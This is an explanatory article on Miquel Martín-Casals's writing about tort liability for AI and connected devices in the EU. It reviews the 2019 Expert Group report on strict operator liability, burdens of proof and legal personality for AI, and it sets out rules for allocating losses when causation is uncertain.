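# Miquel Martín-Casals on tort liability for artificial intelligence in the EU

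## Who is Miquel Martín-Casals, and how is he connected with the EU's 2019 report on AI liability?

Miquel Martín-Casals is a professor of private law at the University of Girona in Spain. He specializes in tort liability, the duty imposed by law, rather than by a contract, to compensate someone for harm. He and Bernhard A. Koch of Austria coordinate the European Group on Tort Law, a network of scholars that drafts model rules for Europe. Since 2019 he has also published on who should pay when an AI system or a connected device causes harm.

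According to the American Law Institute's profile, *Miquel Martin-Casals*, he has written about 180 papers on tort, contract, family law and legislative drafting. Only a handful of his publications deal with AI. The first, a chapter on causation in the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection), appeared in a conference volume in 2019. In 2022 he published an article in English, *An Approach to Some EU Initiatives on the Regulation of Liability*, and a book chapter in Spanish. *Las propuestas de la Unión Europea para regular la responsabilidad civil* (2023) grew out of a talk he gave to the Barcelona bar that June. He also supervises doctoral theses on the subject. The University of Girona's *Theses in progress* lists one on harm from autonomous digital agents and another, supervised jointly with Yves Picod, on liability for robotics and AI.

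In his later articles, Martín-Casals cites *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Sixteen specialists, not including Martín-Casals, wrote it at the invitation of the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

### Career

He studied law in Barcelona, received his doctorate there in 1984 and taught at two of the city's universities before moving to Girona. He took up his chair at Girona in 1993, according to *Miquel Martin-Casals*, an author note by the bookseller Jongbloed.

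He joined the European Group on Tort Law in 1998, and from 2003 to 2005 he sat on the committee that drafted its Principles of European Tort Law. These are non-binding model rules that lawmakers and scholars can use as a common reference where national laws diverge. He and Koch have coordinated the group since 2009, according to his biography published by Climate Principles for Enterprises.

Several of the books he has edited deal with problems that AI raises again. One, from 2010, is about how liability has developed in relation to technological change. *Uncertain Causation in Tort Law* (2015), which he edited with Diego Papayannis, is about cases in which nobody can establish for certain what caused the harm. *The Borderlines of Tort Law* (2019) is about where tort and contract meet. That border matters in a smart home, where the owner may have contracts with the seller, the installer and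 the cloud provider, but an injured guest may have none.

He has also helped to draft legislation. In 2010 two Spanish ministries created a commission to reform the *baremo*, Spain's system for assessing compensation for road accident injuries, and he became its chair in 2011. The commission prepared the preliminary draft of Act 35/2015, which took effect on 1 January 2016. He has continued to use road traffic as a point of comparison, including when he assessed a European Parliament draft on AI in 2022. One of his objections was that the victim of a driverless car could receive less compensation than the victim of an ordinary one.

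### One accident, four kinds of liability

An ordinary road accident can show the differences between the kinds of liability he writes about. A bakery employee driving the company's van hits a cyclist at a junction and breaks her leg.

Fault liability depends on intent or on a failure to take the care required. If the driver was reading his phone, he failed to take that care and owes the cyclist compensation. The cyclist has to prove what care the law required of him, that he fell short of it, and that this caused the collision.

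The driver may have little money, so the injured person may prefer to claim against the bakery. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for harm that another causes while working for them, so the baker can be liable even if he was nowhere near the junction and did nothing wrong.

Strict liability does not depend on whether anyone was careless. Many European countries apply it to motor vehicles. The keeper of the van has to pay when the risk leads to harm because the keeper exposes other people to that risk, controls it and benefits from it. Depending on the statute, the cyclist may have to show little more than that the van was in operation or was somehow involved in the accident.

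Product liability is strict liability for a defect. If the brakes failed because of a manufacturing flaw, the producer has to pay, however carefully it ran its factory. The cyclist has to prove the defect and that it caused her injury. She may never need this claim, because, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies observed, the keeper's insurer often compensates the victim and then pursues the producer.

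Now suppose the van burns out after the crash and there are no witnesses. Either the driver was on his phone or the brakes failed, and no evidence favours one explanation over the other. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact stays unproven and generally lies on the victim. The cyclist therefore loses both her fault claim against the driver and her product claim against the manufacturer, although one of them is very probably responsible. Her strict liability claim against the keeper survives because it does not depend on which explanation is true.

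Courts also differ in how sure they must be of a fact. Most civil-law systems, the type found in continental Europe, traditionally require near certainty, while common-law courts accept any probability above 50 per cent. A legislature can help the victim with a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. If the law presumes that the driver was careless and the evidence burns, the driver may lose because he can't prove he was careful.

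In this vocabulary, causation is the factual link between the defendant's conduct or risk and the harm. Scope of liability is the legal limit on which consequences of a proven cause the defendant must pay for. The van plainly caused the cyclist's broken leg. Scope of liability determines whether the bakery must also pay for the job she missed because she was in hospital on the day of the interview.

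The expert group used a similar accident to show what changes with new technology. A small delivery robot operated by a retailer injures a pedestrian. The robot may have had a defect from the start, the retailer may have skipped a necessary update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may have interfered with it, teenagers may have jumped on it for fun, or a roof tile may have fallen on it. A van could cause the same injury, but the robot accident has more possible causes, and much of the evidence is in software that the pedestrian cannot read. The pedestrian may also lack the fallback that the cyclist had, because motor-vehicle statutes do not necessarily cover a robot on the pavement, and the group found that strict liability for operating computers or software was largely unknown in Europe.

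### Mostly national law

The country where the van hits the cyclist determines which of these claims she has. Malta applies fault liability to traffic accidents. Spain requires fault for property damage but not for injury, so she would have to prove carelessness to recover the price of her bicycle but not to recover for her leg. German law lets an employer escape vicarious liability by showing that it chose and supervised the employee with due care. Austrian tort law limits the employer's liability further, to helpers who were unfit for the task or whom the employer knew to be dangerous. Spain gives victims one year to bring a tort claim, while other countries give three to six.

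Product liability is the main exception to this patchwork. When the expert group was working, the rules came from the 1985 Product Liability Directive (85/374/EEC), which the EU has since replaced with Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Other EU legislation covers only narrow areas of tort law, such as compensation for breaches of data protection or competition law. For road accidents, the EU has harmonised insurance but left liability to each state. Even the 1985 directive did not make the law fully uniform. Member States never settled whether its threshold of 500 ECU (the euro's forerunner) for property damage was a deductible or a minimum loss above which the victim recovered everything.

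In his 2022 article, Martín-Casals called the national rules "extremely disparate" and pointed out that they would govern most harm from AI if the EU enacted nothing new. The Commission had asked its experts to examine this gap in 2018.

### The expert group and its members

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots and AI. In March 2018 the Commission set up its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which had two formations. One dealt with Directive 85/374/EEC, and the other, the New Technologies Formation, wrote the 2019 report. The European Law Institute's *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies* (2019) describes the latter formation's task as helping the Commission develop principles that could guide changes to EU and national law.

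Under the call for applications, the experts were to assess whether existing liability rules suited the new technologies and were still adequate to encourage investment and users' trust. They could recommend changes beyond the existing legislation, but only on non-contractual liability, and they were to leave aside safety rules and technical standards. They met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. With the help of technical specialists, they examined six uses: autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain, autonomous healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere, and drones.

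The report came out on 21 November 2019, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging technologies* (Gómez Ligüerre and García-Micó, 2020). Its recommendations included strict liability for operators of certain risky technologies. The report did not commit the Commission to anything. According to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer told Parliament's legal affairs committee in January 2020 that it was not the Commission's official position.

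Martín-Casals is not among the sixteen members listed in an annex, which include Koch and, from Spain, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell. The annex also lists two institutional observers, the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, but not Martín-Casals or the University of Girona. Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues, in their *Preface* to a volume that reprints the report, confirm that Ernst Karner, Koch and Christiane Wendehorst, three of the volume's four editors, were members. Rosén Fondahn (2022), in *DOIs Members of Expert Group on liability and new technologies*, requested the members' declarations of interest after the group had closed, but the Commission's justice department refused because it considered them personal data.

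His American Law Institute profile is consistent with the annex. It does not mention the Commission's group, although it lists his publications from 2019 and a study group on personal injury to which he belonged from 1999 to 2001.

Two items in Martín-Casals's record could be mistaken for evidence that he worked on the 2019 report. The first is his service on the drafting committee for the Principles of European Tort Law, more than a decade earlier. The Commission's experts had a separate drafting committee, which included Wendehorst and presented the structure of the final report in March 2019, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI President Contributes to the Output of the European Commission's Expert Group* (2019). The second is a speaker's note from Colombia's supreme court, the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *XI Conversatorio Nacional de la Jurisdicción civil, familia, agraria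 y ambiental*, which credits him with regular work for other European expert groups on liability but gives as its example GRERCA, a French-speaking network of researchers.

### The links that do exist

Martín-Casals's closest personal link to the report is Koch, who was coordinating the European Group on Tort Law with him throughout the months Koch sat on the expert group. The other links are citations of Martín-Casals's work in three of the report's 137 footnotes. Footnote 65 cites his 2010 book on technological change in a passage on how legislators from the nineteenth century onwards responded to new machines with strict liability. Footnote 95 cites *The Borderlines of Tort Law* in a passage on countries, such as France, that do not let a victim sue in contract and tort at once.

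Footnote 122 concerns victims who contributed to their own harm. The experts wanted the same criteria to apply to both sides. If two autonomous vehicles collide, for example, the test for the other operator's liability would also govern any reduction in the victim's compensation for the part played by the victim's own vehicle. Lawyers call this the mirror-image rule. The footnote cites a 2004 chapter by Martín-Casals and Ulrich Magnus and notes their reservation that the mirror is rather "blurred".

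The experts did not cite his chapter on the Internet of Things, the only piece he had then published on their exact subject. They did have the book it appeared in, which Staudenmayer co-edited, since footnote 104 of their report cites Koch's chapter in it.

The expert group also drew several times on the Principles of European Tort Law, which he had helped to draft. One passage concerns harm that any of several parties may have caused, when nobody can tell which of them did. Under the Principles, each pays a share that matches the probability that it caused the damage. The expert group thought this fairer overall but saw a disadvantage for the victim, who must collect from every defendant separately and bears the loss if one is insolvent. All this shows that the experts knew his work and the Principles, but it does not make him a contributor to their report.

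Martín-Casals in turn cites the report in his 2022 article, where he refers to the group in the third person, as a body "set up by the EU". He adopts the group's list of seven features that make digital technologies hard for liability law, then rearranges it. He thinks autonomy is probably the most challenging feature and that others, such as vulnerability to cyber-attack, can be grouped under broader headings. In a footnote, he refers readers to Bertolini and Episcopo's critical appraisal of the report.

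## What did the 2019 expert group propose?

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded that Member States' laws already give people harmed by new technology at least basic protection, but that this protection could fail in some cases. The group named seven features of the technology that could weaken the protection: complexity, opacity, openness (a system keeps depending on updates and outside data after its sale), autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data, and vulnerability to attack. Each had grown gradually, but the group considered their combined effect disruptive.

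The group saw three ways in which existing law could go wrong (finding 3). The loss may stay with the victim although someone else controlled the risk, benefited from it or could have insured it more cheaply. A victim may receive less than the victim of a similar accident involving people and ordinary equipment. Or a victim may have a claim in law but find it too expensive to prove. To illustrate unequal treatment, the group described a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen. If a surgeon on its staff had made a comparable mistake, the hospital would have been liable.

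The experts did not look for one rule to fit every technology (finding 4), and they wanted fault liability and strict liability to continue side by side (finding 6). In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), two private-law scholars from Pisa, thought the group had still proposed something close to a single rule. In their view, "AI and other emerging technologies" is too mixed a category to regulate as a whole, and legislators should proceed by type of application, as they have with drones and driverless cars. The group did vary its proposals by risk and setting, but those proposals depend heavily on how it drew the line between high and low risk, which was one of the critics' main targets.

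### Strict liability for the operator

The group considered strict liability appropriate for technologies that, for example, operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm (finding 9). Significance depends on the likely frequency and possible severity of the harm. Novelty alone is not a reason for strict liability. The group argued that people who face similar dangers deserve similar treatment, so if the keeper of a car is strictly liable, the operator of a comparably dangerous robot should be too.

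The group's main candidates for liability without fault were vehicles, drones and robots above a certain weight and speed. A delivery robot qualifies because it moves among pedestrians. A surgical robot may not, even though it can cause severe injuries, because it stays in one place and endangers few people, who usually have other protection, such as a contract with the hospital. The same applies to a fixed factory robot if a compensation scheme covers the workers around it. But if a robot carrying heavy parts leaves the factory because its sensors fail and hits a passer-by, the group would let the passer-by claim without proving fault.

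According to Eurosmart, when the Commission's Dirk Staudenmayer presented the report to Parliament, he said that AI also had to be fully autonomous to count as high-risk. The group's findings contain no such condition.

Bertolini and Episcopo called the test circular, since it does not specify how severe or how frequent the harm must be. An operator might learn only in court, after an accident, which kind of liability applied. There is often little data on the safety of new technologies, and updates keep changing the risk. Bertolini and Episcopo also saw no reason to distinguish public from private places, because a smart-home application could set a house on fire and kill guests who had never accepted the risk. They argued that the group, by concentrating on moving objects, neglected software that trades on financial markets or diagnoses patients.

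The best reply to the charge of uncertainty is that the group was advising legislators and wanted them to settle the details in advance. Bertolini and Episcopo went too far in answering that a statutory list of high-risk applications would make the general definition superfluous. Whoever draws up the list still needs a criterion, and similarity to risks already under strict liability is a usable one. The house fire example is harder to answer, because the guests' families could have more to prove than a pedestrian with a broken ankle. They could still sue for fault or for a product defect, and the group noted that some countries, including Germany and Austria, let guests rely on the host's contracts in certain circumstances.

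The experts discussed at length whether to hold the producer or the owner, user or keeper strictly liable. Malfunctions will cause most accidents once humans stop driving, which favours making the producer liable. But the owner still decides when, where and why to use the machine and benefits directly from it, and producers would pass their insurance costs on to owners through the price anyway. The experts settled on the operator, the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it (finding 10).

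The group used a privately owned self-driving car to show that a technology can have more than one operator. The owner is the frontend operator because they decide what to use the car for, and how often, when and where. The backend operator is the producer or another company that provides cloud navigation, updates the maps and software, and decides when the car needs maintenance. It benefits too, through fees or the data the car generates.

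Strict liability should fall on whichever of the frontend and backend operators has more control over the risk (finding 11). The group did not use benefit to choose between them because benefit is often very hard to quantify. It expected the frontend operator to have more control very often, but less so as technology comes to depend more on backend services. For highly automated cars, it suggested that a legislature could simply designate the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. The provider would then take out insurance and recover the premiums through its fees. Legislators might also have to revise defences that assume a human driver, such as the defence that the accident was unavoidable (finding 12).

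Bertolini and Episcopo objected that this adds a defendant without removing any. After a crash, the victim might have claims against the producer, the backend operator, the owner and the driver. She might sue the weakest of them, typically the owner, who may lack the money to pursue the producer afterwards. The group answered that the operator or its insurer would pay first and then recover from the producer if a defect caused the crash. That works well if the law has named the operator beforehand and required insurance. Otherwise, the victim has to argue which operator had more control over software she can't inspect.

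In his 2022 article, Martín-Casals included the backend operator among the possible new actors to consider when updating the list of people liable for products. He also doubted that strict liability can be "one size fits all", since its rules usually follow the risks of a particular activity. His doubt resembles Bertolini and Episcopo's, but he was commenting on a European Parliament draft, not the group's report.

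### Producers, duties of care and machine helpers

The group proposed that producers be strictly liable for defective products, whether digital or physical (finding 13). The Product Liability Directive 85/374/EEC centred this liability on the moment a product entered circulation. The group wanted to extend it to defects that appear later, while the producer still controls updates (finding 14). Both a faulty update and the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe would count as defects.

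The group also opposed the development risk defence, which lets a producer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect. The group's finding rules out the defence altogether, but its reasoning only supports excluding it where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. That condition could well be met in most cases involving a system that keeps learning after its sale.

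Martín-Casals agreed about later defects. He thought it inappropriate to assess a product only as of the time of sale and preferred to ask what safety the public could expect when the accident happened. He considered it arguable whether the EU should make the development risk defence mandatory, leave the choice to Member States or abolish it.

Fault liability would remain for people who use technology carelessly. Operators should choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it (finding 16). A retailer that keeps its delivery drones flying in a foreseeable storm breaches these duties and may face fault liability in addition to strict liability. Producers should enable operators to meet these duties and should monitor products after sale (finding 17). If a new autopilot function can crash a plane unless the pilot switches it off, the manufacturer has to alert the airline, and the airline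 has to train its pilots.

The group proposed that someone who uses an autonomous machine in place of a human helper should be vicariously liable for it to the same extent as for the helper (finding 18). The hospital using the surgical robot would therefore have to compensate the patient even though it had taken every possible precaution. However, the group intended to leave each country's version of vicarious liability intact, so the German defence of careful selection and supervision could presumably apply to machines too.

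In many countries the helper must also have misbehaved, and it is unclear what misbehaviour means for a robot. The group proposed comparing the robot with a human until robots become better at preventing harm, and then with comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use (finding 19). A robot that makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made has clearly failed to meet the standard. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the court has to ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, as it might with an X-ray machine. The experts called this the most convincing answer but reached no final conclusion.

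### Who has to prove what

The group kept the general rule that the victim has to prove what caused the harm (finding 25). That is often where claims fail. Gómez Ligüerre and García-Micó, citing a Commission evaluation from 2018, report that 53 per cent of unsuccessful product liability cases failed for lack of proof of the defect or of its link to the damage. The group therefore listed six factors that may justify easing the burden of proving causation (finding 26):

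- the likelihood that the technology at least contributed to the harm
- the likelihood that the harm came either from the technology or from another cause within the same sphere
- the risk of a known defect, even if its role in the accident is not evident
- how far anyone can trace and understand afterwards what happened inside the technology
- how far anyone can access and understand the data that it collected and generated
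- the kind and degree of harm, both potential and actual

The group did not weight these factors, and it did not recommend a specific measure because it feared interfering with national procedure. Courts already have ways to make negligence easier to prove. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a pedestrian, who did not have to prove negligence because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been negligent.

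The delivery robot that injured a pedestrian shows how the second factor could work. Suppose a court finds a 30 per cent chance that the missed update caused the injury, 25 per cent for the overloading, 15 per cent for the original defect, and 10 per cent each for the hacker, the teenagers and the roof tile (the figures are invented). No cause is more likely than not, so a pedestrian who has to prove one of them loses, even under the more generous common-law standard.

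The group would add up the likelihoods of the causes attributable to the retailer. If the total significantly exceeds that of all the other causes, the retailer has to prove that none of its causes triggered the accident. With the defect included, the retailer's share is 70 per cent and the burden shifts. Without it, the share is 55 per cent, which passes the 50 per cent threshold that the group mentioned as an example but may not "significantly" exceed the remaining 45. The group did not say which causes belonged to the retailer, so a court would have to decide that first.

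Other findings would shift the burden in more specific situations.

| Finding | What triggers the shift | What the defendant has to disprove |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The technology caused harm, and proving the required safety level or a failure to meet it is disproportionately difficult or costly | A defect |
| 22 | Logged data is missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to it | Whatever the data would have helped to prove |
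| 24 | Someone broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Causation, fault or a defect |
| 27 | The technology caused harm, and proving the standard of care and its breach is disproportionately difficult or costly | Fault |

The group proposed that producers build in logging, similar to a flight recorder, where the records are typically essential for finding out what happened and where logging is proportionate (finding 20). Logging must also respect data protection and trade secrets (finding 21). The group thought it suitable for self-driving cars but not for an AI-equipped doll, which would have to record children's conversations. If two self-driving cars collided and one owner refused to hand over her car's data, the court would presume that her car signalled the other car to go first but then went first itself. If her car never recorded the data, she would have to pay the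 victim but could recover the money from the producer (finding 23).

For safety rules, the group gave the example of a kettle connected to the internet. If a hacker breaks into a home network in a way typical of poorly secured household devices, and the victim shows that the kettle did not meet the legal security standard, the producer has to prove that the hacker got in through a different device. The experts also considered a presumption in favour of producers who complied with the rules, but rejected it because technology changes too fast and producers need a reason to react to new threats before the rules cover them.

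Bertolini and Episcopo doubted that any of this would help victims enough. The condition of "disproportionate" difficulty is vague, so national courts could apply it in very different ways. A victim who no longer has to prove the defect may still have to prove causation. A producer could avoid the presumption by handing over all its logs, but the victim would then have to pay an engineer to interpret them, which would deter many small claims. Showing that a device breaks a safety rule can also require expensive tests. They suggested that it may be necessary to presume both defect and causation and let the producer or operator disprove them. They also thought that a breach of safety rules should lead to liability automatically.

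The group's answer on logs was that victims should receive the data in readable form. It also counted the difficulty of understanding the data as a reason to ease proof of causation, including the link between a defect and the damage. Its kettle example shows that automatic liability would be too strict, because an insecure kettle may have had nothing to do with the break-in. The objection about cost is stronger, because the court decides whether to ease the burden of proof under finding 26, and even readable logs may need an expert to interpret them.

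Martín-Casals was more favourable to these proposals. In 2022 he discussed findings 15, 22, 24 and 26 as ways a new product liability law could make defect and causation easier to prove. In his 2023 article he added that the difficulty of proof depends on how complex an AI system is, not necessarily on how risky it is. That supports the group's decision to tie several of the reversals to difficulty of proof rather than to its high-risk category.

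### Why the group rejected legal personality for AI

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots, possibly an "electronic personality". The idea was highly controversial, and the expert group considered it unnecessary for liability purposes (finding 8).

The expert group argued that even when a fully autonomous system causes harm, the law can generally trace the risk to a human being or an existing legal person, such as a company. Where it can't, the group thought new laws directed at individuals would be better than creating a new category of legal person.

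Legal personality need not include every right that a human has, and in theory a machine could have only obligations. But a liable person pays damages out of assets, and a victim would gain nothing by suing a machine that had none, so someone would have to fund or insure it.

A separate fund, however, caps liability. The group expected victims to try to get around the cap by suing the people behind the machine, as they have done with the people behind companies.

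The group applied this to a self-driving car that is liable in place of its operator. If the car owns €1 million and causes injuries worth €3 million, the victims are €2 million short and have a strong incentive to pursue whoever benefits from the car. If the car has enough assets or insurance to pay everything that existing law would award, the victims are no better or worse off, and the car's personality is "a mere formality". Somebody else has to provide the money in both cases.

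The experts limited their conclusion to liability and present needs. They took no position on company law, including whether an AI could sit on a board.

Bertolini and Episcopo agreed that machines are objects and that refusing them legal personality is probably right for many applications, but they objected to ruling it out in general. A legislature could create a legal person for a particular type of system, much as it does for companies, and require registration, minimum capital and perhaps insurance. The victim would have one obvious party to sue, and those who build and run the system would hold shares, receiving its income and bearing its losses in proportion to their shares.

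The car example leaves out this advantage because it covers only how much the victim receives, not how easily she can find the right defendant. But the group's proposal to designate one registered, insured operator for each self-driving car would make the defendant just as easy to find without creating a new kind of legal person. The case for legal personality would be stronger where many contributors share control and no single operator stands out.

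Gómez Ligüerre and García-Micó agreed with the group and called personality for machines a chimera. They argued that someone, not something, must be liable. Martín-Casals takes no position on legal personality in his 2022 article, saying only that there is no straightforward answer to who should bear the consequences when a system acts autonomously and causes harm.

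## How does he approach causation when many connected devices may have caused the harm?

Even with the help that the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed, a victim would generally still have to prove what caused her harm. Martín-Casals had already written about this difficulty in *Causation and Scope of Liability in the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019), a chapter from a colloquium held in Münster in April 2018, a month after the Commission set up the group. The volume's editors, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019), wrote in their introduction that the Internet of Things has so many layers and actors that establishing the cause of a loss may be difficult or even impossible.

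According to the contents list of *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019), the 28-page chapter opens with the "multiple layers and players" of connected devices and the law's response to technological change. It then covers the shortcomings of Directive 85/374/EEC on causation and the different approaches in European countries. After that, it distinguishes general causation (whether a device can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it did so in this case), and causation from scope of liability. It then discusses the burden of proof.

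Another part compares all-or-nothing liability with proportional liability. It also covers hybrid systems and "channelling", which means directing liability to one person, such as the producer, even if others contributed to the harm. The last part before the conclusion covers foreseeability and intervening causes, which are events that come between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Martín-Casals returned to several of these topics in his 2022 article.

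### Why the cause is hard to find

Martín-Casals pointed out in 2022 that Directive 85/374/EEC did not define causation. It left the standard of proof to national law and had no rule for cases where the cause remains uncertain. It also did not settle whether general causation could play any role, for example when a victim can show that a type of battery can catch fire but not that hers did.

With a conventional product, an expert can often find the defect. The expert group gave the example of a smoke detector that fails to sound. Flawed wiring may be visible, but if the fault is in the firmware, the software built into the device, someone has to analyse the code and check whether it suits the hardware. Martín-Casals added that finding the defect may require expertise that is extremely expensive or that only the manufacturer's employees have.

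He also distinguished autonomy from automation. A heating system that switches on at 18 degrees because its designer chose that threshold is only automated. To be autonomous, it must choose between possible actions using data it has gathered itself, and be able to learn, adapt, anticipate events and cooperate with people and other machines.

An autonomous system's choice, unlike an automated system's, may not be traceable to its designer. The expert group noted that one might even see the system's learning as breaking the causal link between the user's conduct and the harm. The group answered that the law should attribute the system's actions to the operator.

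Opacity is partly an old problem, since companies have always kept technical secrets and complex machines have always needed specialists to explain them. But some AI systems are opaque by design, which Martín-Casals considered new. With some deep learning methods, not even the programmers can explain how the system reached its decision. The victim may then be unable to establish whether the AI contributed to her injury.

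Openness makes it harder to know whom to sue, because the victim may have to find out whether the faulty code was there from the beginning or came with an update, perhaps from a different company.

Connections between devices add possible causes of harm. When a robot injures someone, the robot may be easy to identify, but the cause could be biased data from another company or a failed network connection. Martín-Casals illustrated this with two self-driving cars, citing the German scholar Herbert Zech. Each car exchanges data with nearby vehicles, satellites and the road infrastructure. The cars collide even though each system involved is flawless on its own, which he called a "system failure".

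His example mixes two situations. One possible cause he gave was missing or inaccurate data from one of the systems, which may well be the result of somebody's mistake. The harder situation is when both cars work as designed but fail to communicate properly. Easing the proof of causation would not help the victim much then, because she has no defect to connect with her injury. Strict liability for the operator would help her, because it does not require a defect.

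### Causation and scope under the Principles

The European Group on Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law* propose a future system and do not simply restate what European countries already have in common. They cover causation and scope of liability in separate provisions.

Under the but-for test in Article 3:101, an activity is a cause of the damage if the damage would not have occurred without it. This works well when there is one suspected cause, but it can fail when there are two. In an example from the expert group, a patient's artery is cut during robotic surgery, either because the surgeon made a mistake or because the robot carried out the surgeon's movements wrongly. If the court imagines the operation without one of these errors, the other may still have caused the cut, so neither passes the test. In some countries the patient could therefore receive nothing, although one of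 the two certainly injured her.

Article 3:103, which divides liability according to how likely each activity is to have caused the harm, is meant for cases where many connected devices may have caused it. The article applies if each activity alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

The but-for test also treats too many losses as caused by a defect. Suppose a security flaw in a connected heater lets a hacker into the home network, where he unlocks the front door for a burglar. The owner then has a car accident while driving to the police station to report the theft. Without the flaw, the burglar would not have got in that way and the owner would not have been on that road. Both losses therefore pass the test, but few people would expect the heater's producer to pay for the car.

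That is why the Principles have a second step. Under Article 3:201, whether and how far a person is liable for damage they caused depends on factors such as:

- whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the damage at the time, considering how close it was in time and space and whether it was out of proportion to the normal consequences
- the nature and value of the interest that was harmed
- the basis of liability, such as fault or strict liability
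- the ordinary risks of life
- the purpose of the rule that the defendant broke

The car accident is probably outside the scope of liability because driving is an ordinary risk of life. The burglary is harder to decide. The producer may not have known that the buyer would connect the heater to a lock, which makes the theft harder to foresee. But if the producer broke a cybersecurity rule meant to keep intruders out of home networks, the purpose of that rule supports liability, even though the hacker and the burglar acted in between.

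Foreseeability is likely to be the hardest problem with connected devices, because their producers cannot know every way people will combine them. Martín-Casals linked unpredictability to autonomy and complexity. If producers could escape liability whenever a particular interaction was hard to predict, they would benefit from the feature that makes the technology risky. One answer is to ask only whether they could have foreseen the general kind of harm, such as a fire or a break-in.

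### Three ways to allocate a loss of €100,000

In an invented example, a connected heater starts a fire that causes €100,000 of damage to a house. Investigators find a defective thermostat, for which the heater's maker is responsible, and a faulty update from the company that runs the smart-home platform. Either would have been enough to start the fire. The court considers it 60 per cent likely that the thermostat started it and 40 per cent likely that the update did.

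The table assumes that each company would be liable if its fault had caused the fire, that an insolvent company pays nothing, and that jointly liable companies divide the loss between themselves according to the likelihoods.

| Rule | Heater maker bears | Platform company bears | Victim receives | Victim receives if the platform company is insolvent | Victim receives if the heater maker is insolvent |
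|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, proof above 50% | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| All or nothing, near certainty | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Shares by likelihood (Article 3:103) | €60,000 | €40,000 | €100,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| Joint liability | €60,000 | €40,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |

The advantage of the all-or-nothing rule is that no company pays unless the court is sufficiently convinced that it caused the fire. The court also does not need to settle on an exact percentage, only to decide whether the evidence reaches the threshold. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. On the same evidence, the victim recovers full damages in a common-law court but nothing in a court that requires near certainty.

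The rule can also give companies poor incentives. If ten such fires cause €1 million of damage, on average the heater maker will have caused six of them and the platform company four. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the heater maker pays for all ten, and the platform company has no financial reason to improve its updates. If the courts require near certainty, neither company pays.

Dividing liability by how likely each party is to have caused the harm corrects this. Over ten fires, the heater maker pays €600,000 and the platform company €400,000, which matches the damage each is expected to have caused. The Polish private-law scholar Krupa-Lipińska (2016) compared all three approaches and considered the proportional rule in the Principles the most appropriate.

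In any single case, however, the proportional rule makes one company pay for a fire it did not cause and lets the other pay too little. The court must also estimate how likely each company is to have caused the fire, which may be guesswork when the software is opaque. If the court cannot determine the shares, the rule typically divides the loss equally, according to the expert group, so each company here would pay €50,000.

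Under joint liability (also called solidary or joint and several liability), the victim can demand the whole €100,000 from either company but cannot collect more than that in total. If the heater maker pays, it can recover €40,000 from the platform company. According to the expert group, joint liability is the majority view in Europe when nobody can tell which of several possible causes was decisive. The Draft Common Frame of Reference, another set of European model rules, similarly starts by presuming that each possible wrongdoer caused the damage, and lets each disprove it.

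The objection is that victims may sue whoever is easiest to reach or has the most money. If the heater maker is insolvent, the platform company has to pay €100,000 for a fire that it probably did not cause. Who caused the fire is left to a second dispute between the companies and may never be settled.

When both companies can pay, joint liability leads to the same final result as dividing liability by the likelihood that each caused the harm, although joint liability spares the victim a second claim. The main difference is who bears the risk that one company is insolvent. The victim bears it under Article 3:103, which divides liability by likelihood, while the other company bears it under joint liability. The case for joint liability is therefore stronger when the companies chose to work together and could have checked each other's finances or required insurance.

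### Suppliers that form a unit

The expert group's proposal covers suppliers who cooperate, under a contract or something similar, to provide parts of one "commercial and technological unit". They should be jointly liable when the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which part (finding 29). Whether the parts form a unit depends on whether their marketing is joint or coordinated, how far they depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive their combination is (finding 30).

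In the group's example, burglars rob a smart home because the alarm fails to alert the police. One company made the alarm, another the smart-home equipment and a third the digital platform. The companies have agreed by contract how to make their components work together and how to market them. If the owner can rule out the installer and outside causes, she can sue all three companies. The internet provider is normally not part of the unit because the equipment works with any connection. That could change if the provider sold its service as part of the package.

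In the past, one manufacturer would have supplied the whole alarm, and the group saw no reason why the victim should be worse off because several companies now share the work. Without such a rule, a business might split its system into separate components to obscure who was responsible. The suppliers are also best placed to control how their products interact and to agree in advance who pays for accidents.

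The disadvantages are that the boundaries are uncertain and companies may be penalized for cooperating. A small sensor company might avoid a joint marketing deal if it could end up paying for a larger partner's mistake. A contract dividing the costs would do little to protect the company if the partner became insolvent, so it would need insurance or other security.

The group also applied the idea to claims between the liable parties (finding 31). Normally, a party that has paid the victim can recover from each of the others only their own share. Members of a unit would instead be jointly liable for their combined share. Suppose an electrician outside the unit has paid the whole €100,000 but should bear only €20,000. He could claim the remaining €80,000 from either the heater maker or the platform company, so he would not lose out if one of them was insolvent.

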